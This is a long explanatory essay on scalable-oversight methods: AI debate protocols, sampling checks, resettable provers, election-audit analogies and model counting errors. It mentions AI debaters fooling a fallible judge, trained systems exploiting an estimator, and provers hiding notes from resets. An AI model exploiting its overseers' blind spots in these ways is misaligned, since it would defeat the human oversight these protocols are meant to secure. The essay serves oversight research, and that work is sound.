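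Suppose Alice's claim at some level is false but passes the first two steps. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their label weights sum to at least 1, and all the label weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he follows false claims all the way to the expert with probability at least ρ^−d.

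At a depth of three, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64 when ρ = 4 and at least 1 in 125,000 when ρ = 50. To catch a false claim with 99% probability, the judge would have to run the debate 293 times when ρ = 4 and about 576,000 times when ρ = 50. If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. Compared with checking all of them, sampling saves a great deal of work when ρ = 4 but less than half of it when ρ = 50.

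An honest Alice never loses if she has an argument within the limit and answers every smaller claim correctly. She has to answer all 99 claims at each level, since she doesn't know which one Bob will choose. Bob has much less to do, and for a majority vote his strategy is so simple that the judge could carry it out without an honest opponent.

### Why Bob can't do better by asking cleverly

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can use many fewer verdicts than this one. Suppose a correct argument has depth d, the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, and the questions at the bottom are all different. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the expert's verdicts are, a protocol must ask for at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d verdicts. With an error of 1%, ρ = 4 and a depth of three, the minimum is 63 verdicts, compared with this protocol's 293.

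This follows from the block weights. If we pick a sensitive block at random in a one-level argument, with probability proportional to its weight, each label is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ. A checker that asks for m verdicts therefore asks about a label in the chosen block with probability at most m/ρ, so there is some fixed block for which this probability is at most m/ρ. Reversing the verdicts in that block changes the correct conclusion, but the checker usually won't notice. For an exact count of M items, ρ is M and each block is a single item, so this becomes the one-item argument.

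The lower bound counts the verdicts that Bob and the judge need together, so it is consistent with the halving debate, which settles an exact count with a single verdict from the expert. In that debate, Bob must know the verdicts on all the other items to decide which half to name. If Bob can already predict the expert, he gives the judge an advantage that random sampling can't match.

### Prover-estimator debate

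The protocol improves on an earlier way of handling errors that neither debater can find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains only if she has the direction right, and her gain is proportional to the size of Bob's error. The next level tests that estimate against Bob's estimates for smaller claims, and at the last level the expert's verdict replaces those estimates.

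Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 99 parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob can give each part a 1/99 chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks, his estimate will almost certainly be off by only about one percentage point, so she gains very little.

The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, and they are. If Bob treats the claims as independent and gives each a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37% chance by his figures, yet Alice can't find a claim where he is off by more than one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. If no stable argument exists, Alice may fail to prove a true conclusion, but Bob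 can still defeat false ones.

The 2025 guarantee is weaker in several ways. It holds on average over a range of questions, so the debate may go wrong on a particular one, whereas Li and colleagues' bound applies to every false claim. Bob's winning strategy also has to respond to one that Alice has already committed to, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. In Li and colleagues' newer protocol, Bob samples in the same way regardless of Alice's strategy, and an honest Alice wins whatever he does.

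The protocols also differ in how much computation they require. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's computation for q parts contains the factor 2^(2q). This factor is about a million for ten parts and 4 × 10^59 for 99, so a vote among 99 papers is far too large for a single step. In the 2026 protocol, Alice gives 99 labels for 99 parts, and Bob does a simple calculation.

Li and colleagues also expect their game to be easier to train, because neither player has to adapt to the other, but they report no training experiments. Easier training would be welcome because, in Guan and Hou's experiments, systems trained on a prover–estimator game learned to exploit the estimator.

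### Seventeen labels or 330 papers

A judge could also ignore Alice, draw papers at random and ask the expert about each one. Comparing the two methods shows how much her labels help.

If two thirds of the papers are labeled "supporting" but the majority claim is false, each independent check of such a label finds nothing wrong with probability at most 3/4. The probability that 17 checks all find nothing wrong is therefore at most 0.75^17, or about 0.75%, which is enough for an error of 1%. With 16 checks, the bound is still just above 1%.

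Without labels, the judge has to tell a true share of two thirds from a true share of one half. The natural cut-off is 7/12, which is 1/12 from each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for random samples, the chance that the share in a sample of n papers is off by 1/12 or more in a given direction is at most e^(−2n/144). For this bound to be at most 1%, n must be at least 72 × ln 100, or 332. This overestimates the sample needed. A more exact calculation gives about 190 papers, which is still eleven times as many as 17.

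The gap widens quickly as the margin shrinks. These figures are for independent draws from a very large literature.

| Real share, correctly labelled | Checks of Alice's labels | Blind samples, by Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 17 | 332 |
| 0.55 | 49 | 3,685 |
| 0.51 | 233 | 92,104 |

When the distance from one half is ten times smaller, the judge needs about ten times as many label checks but a hundred times as many blind samples. A wrong label is direct evidence against Alice, but a paper that doesn't support the model is only weak evidence against a majority, because a third of the papers wouldn't support it even if she were right.

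If all 17 labels are correct, the judge has good evidence that fewer than a quarter of Alice's "supporting" labels are wrong, and so that most papers support the claim. But the share could still be 55% rather than two thirds. A blind sample, by contrast, estimates the share itself and works even if nobody has labelled the papers.

Alice also has to predict the expert very accurately. If 1% of her "supporting" labels are wrong by accident, she fails at least one of the 17 checks about 16% of the time, even though her conclusion is true. The judge can allow for this by making 31 checks and accepting up to two mistakes. The chance of accepting a false majority then stays below 1%, as does the chance of rejecting a true one when Alice has that error rate.

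### What election auditors know about lists

Election officials face the same choice when they check a machine count against the paper ballots. In a polling audit, they draw ballots at random and see whether the reported winner is ahead. In a comparison audit, they check the machine's record of individual ballots against the paper. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives the number of ballots needed as proportional to log(1/α)/μ² for polling and log(1/α)/μ for comparison. α is the highest acceptable chance of missing a wrong outcome, and μ is the gap between the candidates as a fraction of all ballots. For a gap of 1% and α = 5%, the paper cites about 1,200 ballots for a comparison audit.

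The saving depends on Alice fixing all her labels before Bob picks a paper to check. If she could wait, she would label only the paper he picked, and label it correctly. Similarly, *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that the voting system must commit to its reading of each ballot in a way that links the record to the paper ballot.

The auditors also need to know how many ballots there are. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in this inventory can invalidate an audit if they are about as large as the gap between the candidates. In the debate, Alice could leave 300 opposing papers off her list. Bob would then find every label correct, even though most papers might not support the claim. Compiling a complete list can take far longer than checking the labels. In Fuller and colleagues' model, counting the ballots in each batch takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in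 large states at moderate margins.

The proposed remedy is to check the inventory by sampling too. Officials get a rough size for each batch, for example by weighing it, and compare this with the machine's figure. They then count a random selection of batches by hand. Under the model, this would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster for California with a gap of 3%. A judge could similarly pick a few journals or years at random and check that Alice's list contains every relevant paper from them.

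It also matters whether the judge draws from the list of papers or from the papers themselves. In an election audit, if auditors pick a physical ballot and then look up its record, they never check records that match no ballot. Fuller and colleagues add a separate test to limit fraud that uses such records. Bob avoids the problem by drawing from Alice's list, since he would notice if one of her papers didn't exist.

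### One prover and a computation that tolerates errors

The judge can also check conclusions with a wide margin when there is only one prover and the conclusion comes from a long computation instead of a simple vote. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their most efficient protocol for this case has three steps:

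1. The prover runs the computation and commits to the full list of questions and answers, in a way that lets it reveal single entries later.
2. It proves that these answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the output is false but the proof in the second step is sound, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. The judge misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%, and checking more entries lowers that probability. The commitment relies on cryptography, but Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power, though these require more work from the judge.

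For the two-thirds majority, at least 1/6 of all labels must be wrong if the claim is false. A judge who picks evenly among all 900 labels needs 26 checks for an error of 1%, while Bob needs 17. The judge needs more because a third of the checks go to papers that Alice marked as not supporting, where a mistake can't help her. Li and colleagues note that robustness is the special case of their measure in which every answer has the same weight.

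In a vote this small, the judge can add up the labels, so the second step isn't needed. That step becomes useful when there are too many answers to send, or when one answer determines the next question.

### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptographic commitment with the ability to reset an AI model, which can't be done with a human witness. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask something else, and the model will have no memory of the first question.

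In their protocol, the prover computes an encoded record of the whole computation but doesn't send it. To read an entry, the judge restores the prover to its state when the record was complete and asks for that entry. The prover therefore can't adapt its answer to the judge's other questions, just as if it had written the record down. The judge still asks the oracle only about 1/ε questions, up to logarithmic factors, and the proof holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. The proof fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't restore.

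Guan and colleagues tested this with a six-pixel classifier of handwritten digits like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle returns whether the classifier classifies a selection of pixels as a given digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random selections from one image and outputs whether a majority are classified as that digit. The smallest version makes 2^8 queries and the largest makes 2^26, or about 67 million. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries at every size, with a soundness error of 2^−40. For the largest version, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

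The number of queries stayed the same because the margin did. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, so the correct digit typically received about 80% of the votes. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the smallest version gave the right answer and had a robustness of at least 1/8. The test therefore doesn't show how often a realistic task would be robust enough.

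They also concede that the judge could have estimated the vote without a prover, by directly sampling about as many selections as the protocol needs. At that margin, 76 blind samples would give the right answer more than 99% of the time. By Hoeffding's bound, about 155 samples, only about twice as many as the protocol needs, would be enough for an error probability of 2^−40. The protocol should be more useful for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, but the experiment included none.

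### True claims with a narrow margin

All these methods reject some true claims. With 900 papers and ρ = 4, Alice can prove that there is a majority only if at least 600 papers support the model, and that there is no majority only if at most 301 do. If the number is in between, she can't prove either answer. Raising ρ to 50 narrows this gap to between 442 and 459 papers, but Bob then needs about twelve times as many checks for one level and almost 2,000 times as many for three.

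Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural. They argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that requires every piece of evidence to be right when each piece rests on fuzzy human judgment. Chen and colleagues think an output isn't very meaningful if a few human errors would change it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their stability requirement to repeating a meta-analysis with each study left out in turn, to see whether the result depends on any one study.

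The argument is convincing for very narrow margins. Suppose the expert's verdict on each paper has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and 451 of the 900 papers really support the model. Even if the expert read all 900, the count would typically be off by six or seven and would fall short of a majority nearly half the time, so no protocol can reliably establish that most of the papers support the model.

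But the argument doesn't justify a limit as low as 4. If 480 papers support the model, the fractional block sensitivity is 16, yet the same expert would wrongly find no majority only about once in 40,000 times. Even if all the mistakes went in the same direction, a 5% error rate could change the count by at most 45 papers, so 496 supporting papers would be enough, and the fractional block sensitivity at that count is about 11. Claims with 496 to 599 supporting papers fail the test at ρ = 4 because they take more work to check, not because the expert is too unreliable to support them.

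Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make more tasks robust. This makes each verdict more reliable if people err independently, but it doesn't widen the margin between 451 and 450 papers. In the worst case, it makes the conclusion more fragile. If five experts read each paper and all agree, three wrong answers about one paper are enough to overturn the result. Three in 4,500 answers is a smaller fraction than one in 900, and the fractional block sensitivity rises from 451 to about 752. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that enough independent evidence for each judgment can make an argument stable in their sense, but they caution that asking the oracle more questions can't establish that the evidence is independent.

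Some important claims have little or no margin, though each judgment may be fairly clear. Elections are sometimes decided by a few votes, and people still accept the result. In Chen and colleagues' example of a legal contract, a single faulty passage refutes the claim that every passage is correct. If Bob can find that passage, he can point to it. If he can't, Alice may have to make a weaker claim. For a contract with 1,000 passages, a judge who wants a 99% chance of catching a single faulty one by random sampling has to check 990. If Alice claims only that at most ten are faulty, checking about 340 is enough.

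## An everyday pigeonhole argument: where informal counts stop being checkable

A contract is already divided into passages, but many everyday claims about numbers have no list behind them. Some are still easy to check. The classic example is that two Londoners must have the same number of hairs on their heads. *The pigeonhole principle, two centuries before Dirichlet* (Rittaud and Heeffer, 2013) traces the idea to a single sentence that the French Jesuit Jean Leurechon published in 1622.

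### Two Londoners with the same number of hairs

The argument has three premises:

1. London has at least a certain number of people.
2. Nobody has more than a certain number of hairs.
3. At any given moment, each person has exactly one hair count.

For the first premise, City Population's *London* lists an estimate of 9,122,909 residents in mid-2025. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) defines residents in *Population estimates for England and Wales* (2026) as people who live in the country for 12 months or more. It excludes visitors and warns that the figures are uncertain.

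For the second, Scientific American's *The World's Simplest Theorem* gives the usual number of hairs as 90,000 to 150,000 and treats a million as a safe upper limit. Scalp measurements make a million look very unlikely, though nobody has inspected every head in London. *Standardization and Validation of Scalp Surface Area Measurement* (Patel and Patel, 2026) reports an average scalp area of 492 cm² among 25 adults, with a maximum of 593 cm². An average scalp with 100,000 hairs has about 200 per square centimetre. A million hairs on the largest scalp would mean almost 1,700 per square centimetre, more than eight times as many.

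The third premise is necessary because people shed 100 to 150 hairs a day, according to *Exosomal microRNA-Based therapies for skin diseases*. We can fix the moment as noon on 30 June 2025. Each person had exactly one hair count then, though nobody knows what it was. There are 1,000,001 possible counts, from 0 to 1,000,000, and over nine million people, so at least two people had the same count.

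It is easy to forget that zero is a possible hair count. Rittaud and Heeffer quote a French book of 1624 with an example of 100 men, the hairiest of whom has 99 hairs. According to the book, if 99 of the men have different counts from 1 to 99, the hundredth must match one of them. But he could be bald, and then all 100 men would have different counts. The same mistake would make no difference in London, where people far outnumber the possible hair counts.

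In an anecdote published in 1737, the philosopher Pierre Nicole tells Madame de Longueville that two Parisians must have the same number of hairs. She replies that he can't be sure until he has counted the hairs of those two men. She is asking for a witness, which the argument doesn't need. In fact, a witness would be harder to check than the argument. Patel and Patel compared two ways of counting the hairs on the crown of the head in 50 people. The averages differed by only 2,430 hairs, but on a single head the difference could plausibly be as large as 29,500. A judge who used these methods could not tell whether two people had exactly the same count. (Two completely bald people would be an easy witness, but the argument also works without them, provided that more than a million Londoners have hair.)

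### Why loose definitions don't matter here

The argument would fail only if the population estimate were too high by more than eight million, or 89%, or if someone had more than nine million hairs. The conclusion's fractional block sensitivity, a measure of its fragility, is about 1.12, close to the minimum of 1.

The debaters can therefore disagree about who counts as a Londoner and whether a broken hair counts as a hair, as long as they apply the same definitions to everyone. Their definitions affect which people match, but under any reasonable definition there are still far more people than possible hair counts.

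The same figures can also support a claim with a narrow margin. At least ten Londoners must share a hair count, because nine people for each of the 1,000,001 possible counts would make only 9,000,009. But this doesn't follow if the population is 1.4% smaller, or if we use the 2021 census figure of 8,799,728. In the city's northern sub-region, where Trust for London gives a population of 996,334, the argument can't show that even two people share a count. It does work there with Nicole's limit of 200,000 hairs, but then the judge needs better evidence that nobody in north London has more.

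### A lead of four outages

Suppose an AI debater reads a company's records and claims that faulty software updates caused more of last year's outages than operators' mistakes did. Alice counts 52 outages from updates and 48 from operators. Moving two outages from updates to operators would produce a tie, so details that didn't matter in the hair argument can decide the result here.

The debaters may not agree on which outages to count. Alice includes the 100 that lasted more than ten minutes. If Bob includes those that lasted more than five, he adds another 20. If updates caused 7 of these and operators caused 13, the totals become 59 for updates and 61 for operators. Both debaters have counted correctly, so the judge can't settle the matter by examining any one outage. Holland and colleagues point out that debaters can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, and here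 Alice's choice of cut-off decides who wins.

Alice may also count the same outage twice. If an update brings down both billing and login, two teams may each report the outage. Suppose five of Alice's 52 reports repeat others on her list. Then updates caused only 47 outages, one fewer than operators did. The judge can't discover this by checking reports one at a time, because each describes a real outage that an update caused. The 52 reports form 1,326 pairs, and if only five pairs are duplicates, the judge has to compare about 600 randomly chosen pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. Bob can save the judge this work by pointing to two reports of the same outage.

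Some outages are borderline, as when an update introduces a fault that does no harm until an operator ignores a warning. Suppose updates clearly caused 44 outages, operators clearly caused 46, and the other 10 were borderline. Alice reaches her total by assigning eight of the ten to updates. If Bob assigns only three to updates, his count is 53 for operators and 47 for updates, and neither debater has made a factual mistake. A halving debate would lead to one of the ten, and the verdict would depend on what the judge thinks "caused" means.

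People can disagree even about whether a request specifies an exact number. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), annotators judged whether several wordings of an instruction asked for an exact count. They said yes at least 90% of the time for every wording, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Another problem arises when an outage can have several causes. Suppose Alice finds that updates contributed to 60 of the 100 outages and concludes that operators were responsible for at most 40. That follows only if each outage has a single cause. Operators could have contributed to 70 outages, more than updates did, in which case at least 30 outages involved both.

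Pigeonhole claims can fail in a similar way if an item's slot changes over time. If three engineers each use one of two desks, at least two of them must use the same desk. But if they work different shifts, they may never be at that desk at the same time. This is why the hair argument has to specify a single moment at which people's hair counts are compared.

### Reports that fool the judge

So far, the judge has classified every report correctly. Now suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the reports that have nothing to do with updates. At a company with 10,000 reports, of which only 40 describe outages that updates caused, the judge would wrongly accept about 100 of the others. If Alice can predict which ones, she can submit a list of those 100 plus the 40 that belong there. Bob can challenge any report on the list, but the judge will side with Alice every time. The judge would therefore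 be wrong about roughly 71% of the reports on Alice's list.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests addressing this problem by letting Bob overrule the judge on a limited fraction of questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive that many errors, wherever they occur. If Bob may reject 1% of the 10,000 reports, he can remove all 100 false ones. But if Alice is honest and has 140 genuine reports, he can remove 100 of those instead. Honest debaters therefore need a wide margin. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter.

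The post proposes stopping Bob from rejecting too much by saving a copy of him at the start and asking it which answers it would overrule. The judge tests the copy on a sample of questions to check that it stays within the limit, resetting it after each one. The post acknowledges that Bob might have to work out a great deal in advance. It is also unclear which questions to sample, because the judge may be reliable on questions people normally ask but not on ones debaters have learned to ask. Somebody also has to estimate the judge's error rate. One suggestion is to have a larger team of experts spend more time on some of the same questions.

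Alice doesn't have to be trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

The judge may also make the same mistake on many similar items. Suppose operators really caused 55 of 100 outages and updates caused 45. If the judge misclassifies each outage with an independent 10% chance, updates will come out ahead only about 7% of the time. But if the judge always blames the update when an operator restarted a server afterwards, and this happened in ten of the operators' outages, updates will come out ahead by 55 to 45 every time. A second judge with the same habit won't help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, identify human evaluators' biases as a source of such systematic errors.

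An argument can go wrong for a similar reason even when the count is correct. Bowkis and colleagues warn about safety assessments that combine many experiments with shared methods or assumptions. Suppose ten experiments all find that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are misleading is about 1 in 6,800. If their errors all come from a fault in one shared test environment, that chance can be as high as 10%.

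There seems to be no published experiment on debate before a judge about counting or other aggregate questions. The closest is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 models, including Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss. Teams of five discussed rough numerical estimates without an opponent trying to win. The models came to agree with one another without getting much closer to the truth. By the third round, the typical spread of estimates within a team was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, but the error that team members shared on each question was still 2.3 to 2.9 orders of magnitude, typically a factor of more than 200. This shared error had changed by no more than 0.1 orders of magnitude since the first round.

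### Many small checks or one large one

Even a careful judge occasionally makes mistakes. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of completing 30 checks without one is 0.99^30, or 74%. With 100 checks, it is 37%.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person should nevertheless divide a review into many small checks. In their protocol, the reviewer asks a language model for details and checks the replies, rejecting the claim as soon as one check fails. Suppose that a check, if carried out correctly, catches a false claim with probability at least p. Let c be the probability that the reviewer carries it out correctly, and a the probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply. After n checks:

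- a false claim survives with probability at most (1 − cp)^n
- a true claim survives with probability at least (ac)^n

Adding checks lowers both numbers, so the review is useful only if, for some number of checks, the first is small enough and the second is still large enough.

Whether random checks can test Alice's claim depends largely on the margin, the share of items on her list that must be wrong for the claim to be false. Suppose the model always replies adequately and the reviewer is right 99% of the time. If the margin is a quarter of the list, 11 checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below 5%, and a true claim survives about 90% of the time. If the margin is one item in 100, the reviewer needs 302 checks to meet the same 5% limit and has only about a 5% chance of completing them without a mistake.

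One large check may not be reliable either, because a person has to keep much more in mind. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer can verify the product of two matrices by multiplying them directly or by running five quick randomized tests. The aim is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
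|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small tests meet both targets. But the figures for mental effort are assumptions, and halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication lets it meet both targets too. Dividing a fixed amount of effort among several checks leaves less for each one, so each check must be much easier than the full review. A more expert reviewer may find the full review easy enough that dividing it doesn't help.

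The checks don't need to be independent, but the bounds must hold whatever has happened earlier and whatever the model replies. If Alice can steer the reviewer to items the reviewer always misjudges, the assumed 99% no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues illustrate one precaution with a conference schedule. The organizer writes down every requirement before the conversation begins and draws some of them at random. Follow-up questions are allowed, but the guarantee comes from the random draws.

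Experiments with people give some reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 work by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

### Language models miscount ordinary material

Totals still need checking when a language model replaces the human judge. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), five model judges gave word counts from 79 to 120 for the same short text. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 79 words and marked the text down for being short. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated about 120 and considered the text similar in length to those it was compared with.

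In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) had four models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, count lists with almost none of the difficulties of the outage example. The lists had a clear separator, no duplicates and nothing that didn't belong. Accuracy still depended on whether the items were cities, chemicals, names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. The gap between the best and worst categories was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Marking the start and end of every item made no difference for o3, and more reasoning tended to widen its gap. Gaps also remained in a test where the models could run Python, although a short program can count such a list perfectly.

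Listing items one by one helps models count them. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 records in passages of different lengths and asked open models, including Qwen3 (2025) and Gemma-4 (2026), to count them. In short passages, the median accuracy of models that answered immediately fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for 20. Letting the models reason first, which usually meant listing the records, raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Mistakes still accumulate, as they do for a human reviewer. If a model has an independent 1% chance of missing each record, it will count 20 correctly only 82% of the time.

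Video is harder because the model has to find the items and recognize when the same one reappears. In *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting*, Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 152 videos, each more than half an hour long. Some questions asked for a list, such as every instrument the participants play, and others for a number, such as how many yellow cards appear in a match.

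| | Lists (F1 score) | Exact counts |
|---|---|---|
| Best model average | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| People | 78.6% | 83.0% |

The F1 score penalizes both missing items and wrong ones, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Models that made better lists also tended to count more accurately, which suggests that their main problem was finding the right items rather than adding them up. The supporting scenes were typically brief but spread over almost 14 minutes of video on average. Even people gave the wrong number about one time in six, so a human judge couldn't rely on a count from a single viewing.

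Results of this kind don't seem to be available for the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may do much better. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to a limit of 8 to 12 words between 49% and 74% of the time, depending on how the request was worded, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so at least 98% of the time.

### Fixing the list and the definition

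Alice and Bob can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a numbered list of outages before either states a total. The list needs a rule for the period it covers and the minimum length of an outage, and another for when two reports describe the same outage. Tsuchiya and colleagues had to make such a rule for their videos, where annotators merged repeated appearances within five seconds of each other. Once the list is fixed, Alice can give every number a label, and the debaters can use the halving debate. They still have to settle borderline cases, and the judge may still misread a report.

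A wide enough lead can settle the claim despite the remaining errors if the debaters can agree on how many there could be at most. Removing a duplicate from the updates' total reduces their lead by one, while reassigning an outage to operators reduces it by two. Suppose there may be five duplicates, six borderline cases that Alice assigned to updates and four other outages wrongly assigned in her favour. Together these could reduce the lead by 5 + 12 + 8 = 25. Her claim would still hold at 63 to 37, but might not at 62 to 38. If outages may be missing from the list, Alice needs a larger lead.

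Checking randomly chosen labels can limit the number of ordinary mistakes, but it won't reveal duplicates or errors that the judge makes consistently. The judge needs to compare reports with one another to find duplicates, and to have people who are likely to make different mistakes check a sample of Alice's list to find the consistent errors.

The debaters could also replace "caused by an update" with a formal definition. For example, an outage might count if it began within 30 minutes of an update and ended when engineers reversed that update. If the company's logs record these times, a program can compute the totals and the judge can rerun it. The debaters would then argue about whether the definition fits the original question. Zhang and colleagues mention the same difficulty in mathematics, where a proof assistant may correctly check a theorem that doesn't match the informal claim.

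Bob can challenge the definition with specific outages that it classifies wrongly. The judge can examine each one, but one exception doesn't necessarily overturn the conclusion. If the program reports 52 to 48, Bob needs two outages that it wrongly attributes to updates instead of operators. If it reports 63 to 37, he needs 13. The challenge succeeds only if Bob can find the exceptions and the judge recognizes them.

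The choice of definition can still give Alice an unfair advantage. Suppose 46 of the 100 outages count as caused by updates under a ten-minute limit, and 52 under a 30-minute limit. If Alice sees both totals first, she can choose the limit that makes her claim true. The judge could require her to choose before anyone runs the program, or let Bob substitute any other definition that the judge finds reasonable. Under the second rule, Alice can win only if her claim holds for every such definition, as the claim about Londoners' hair does.
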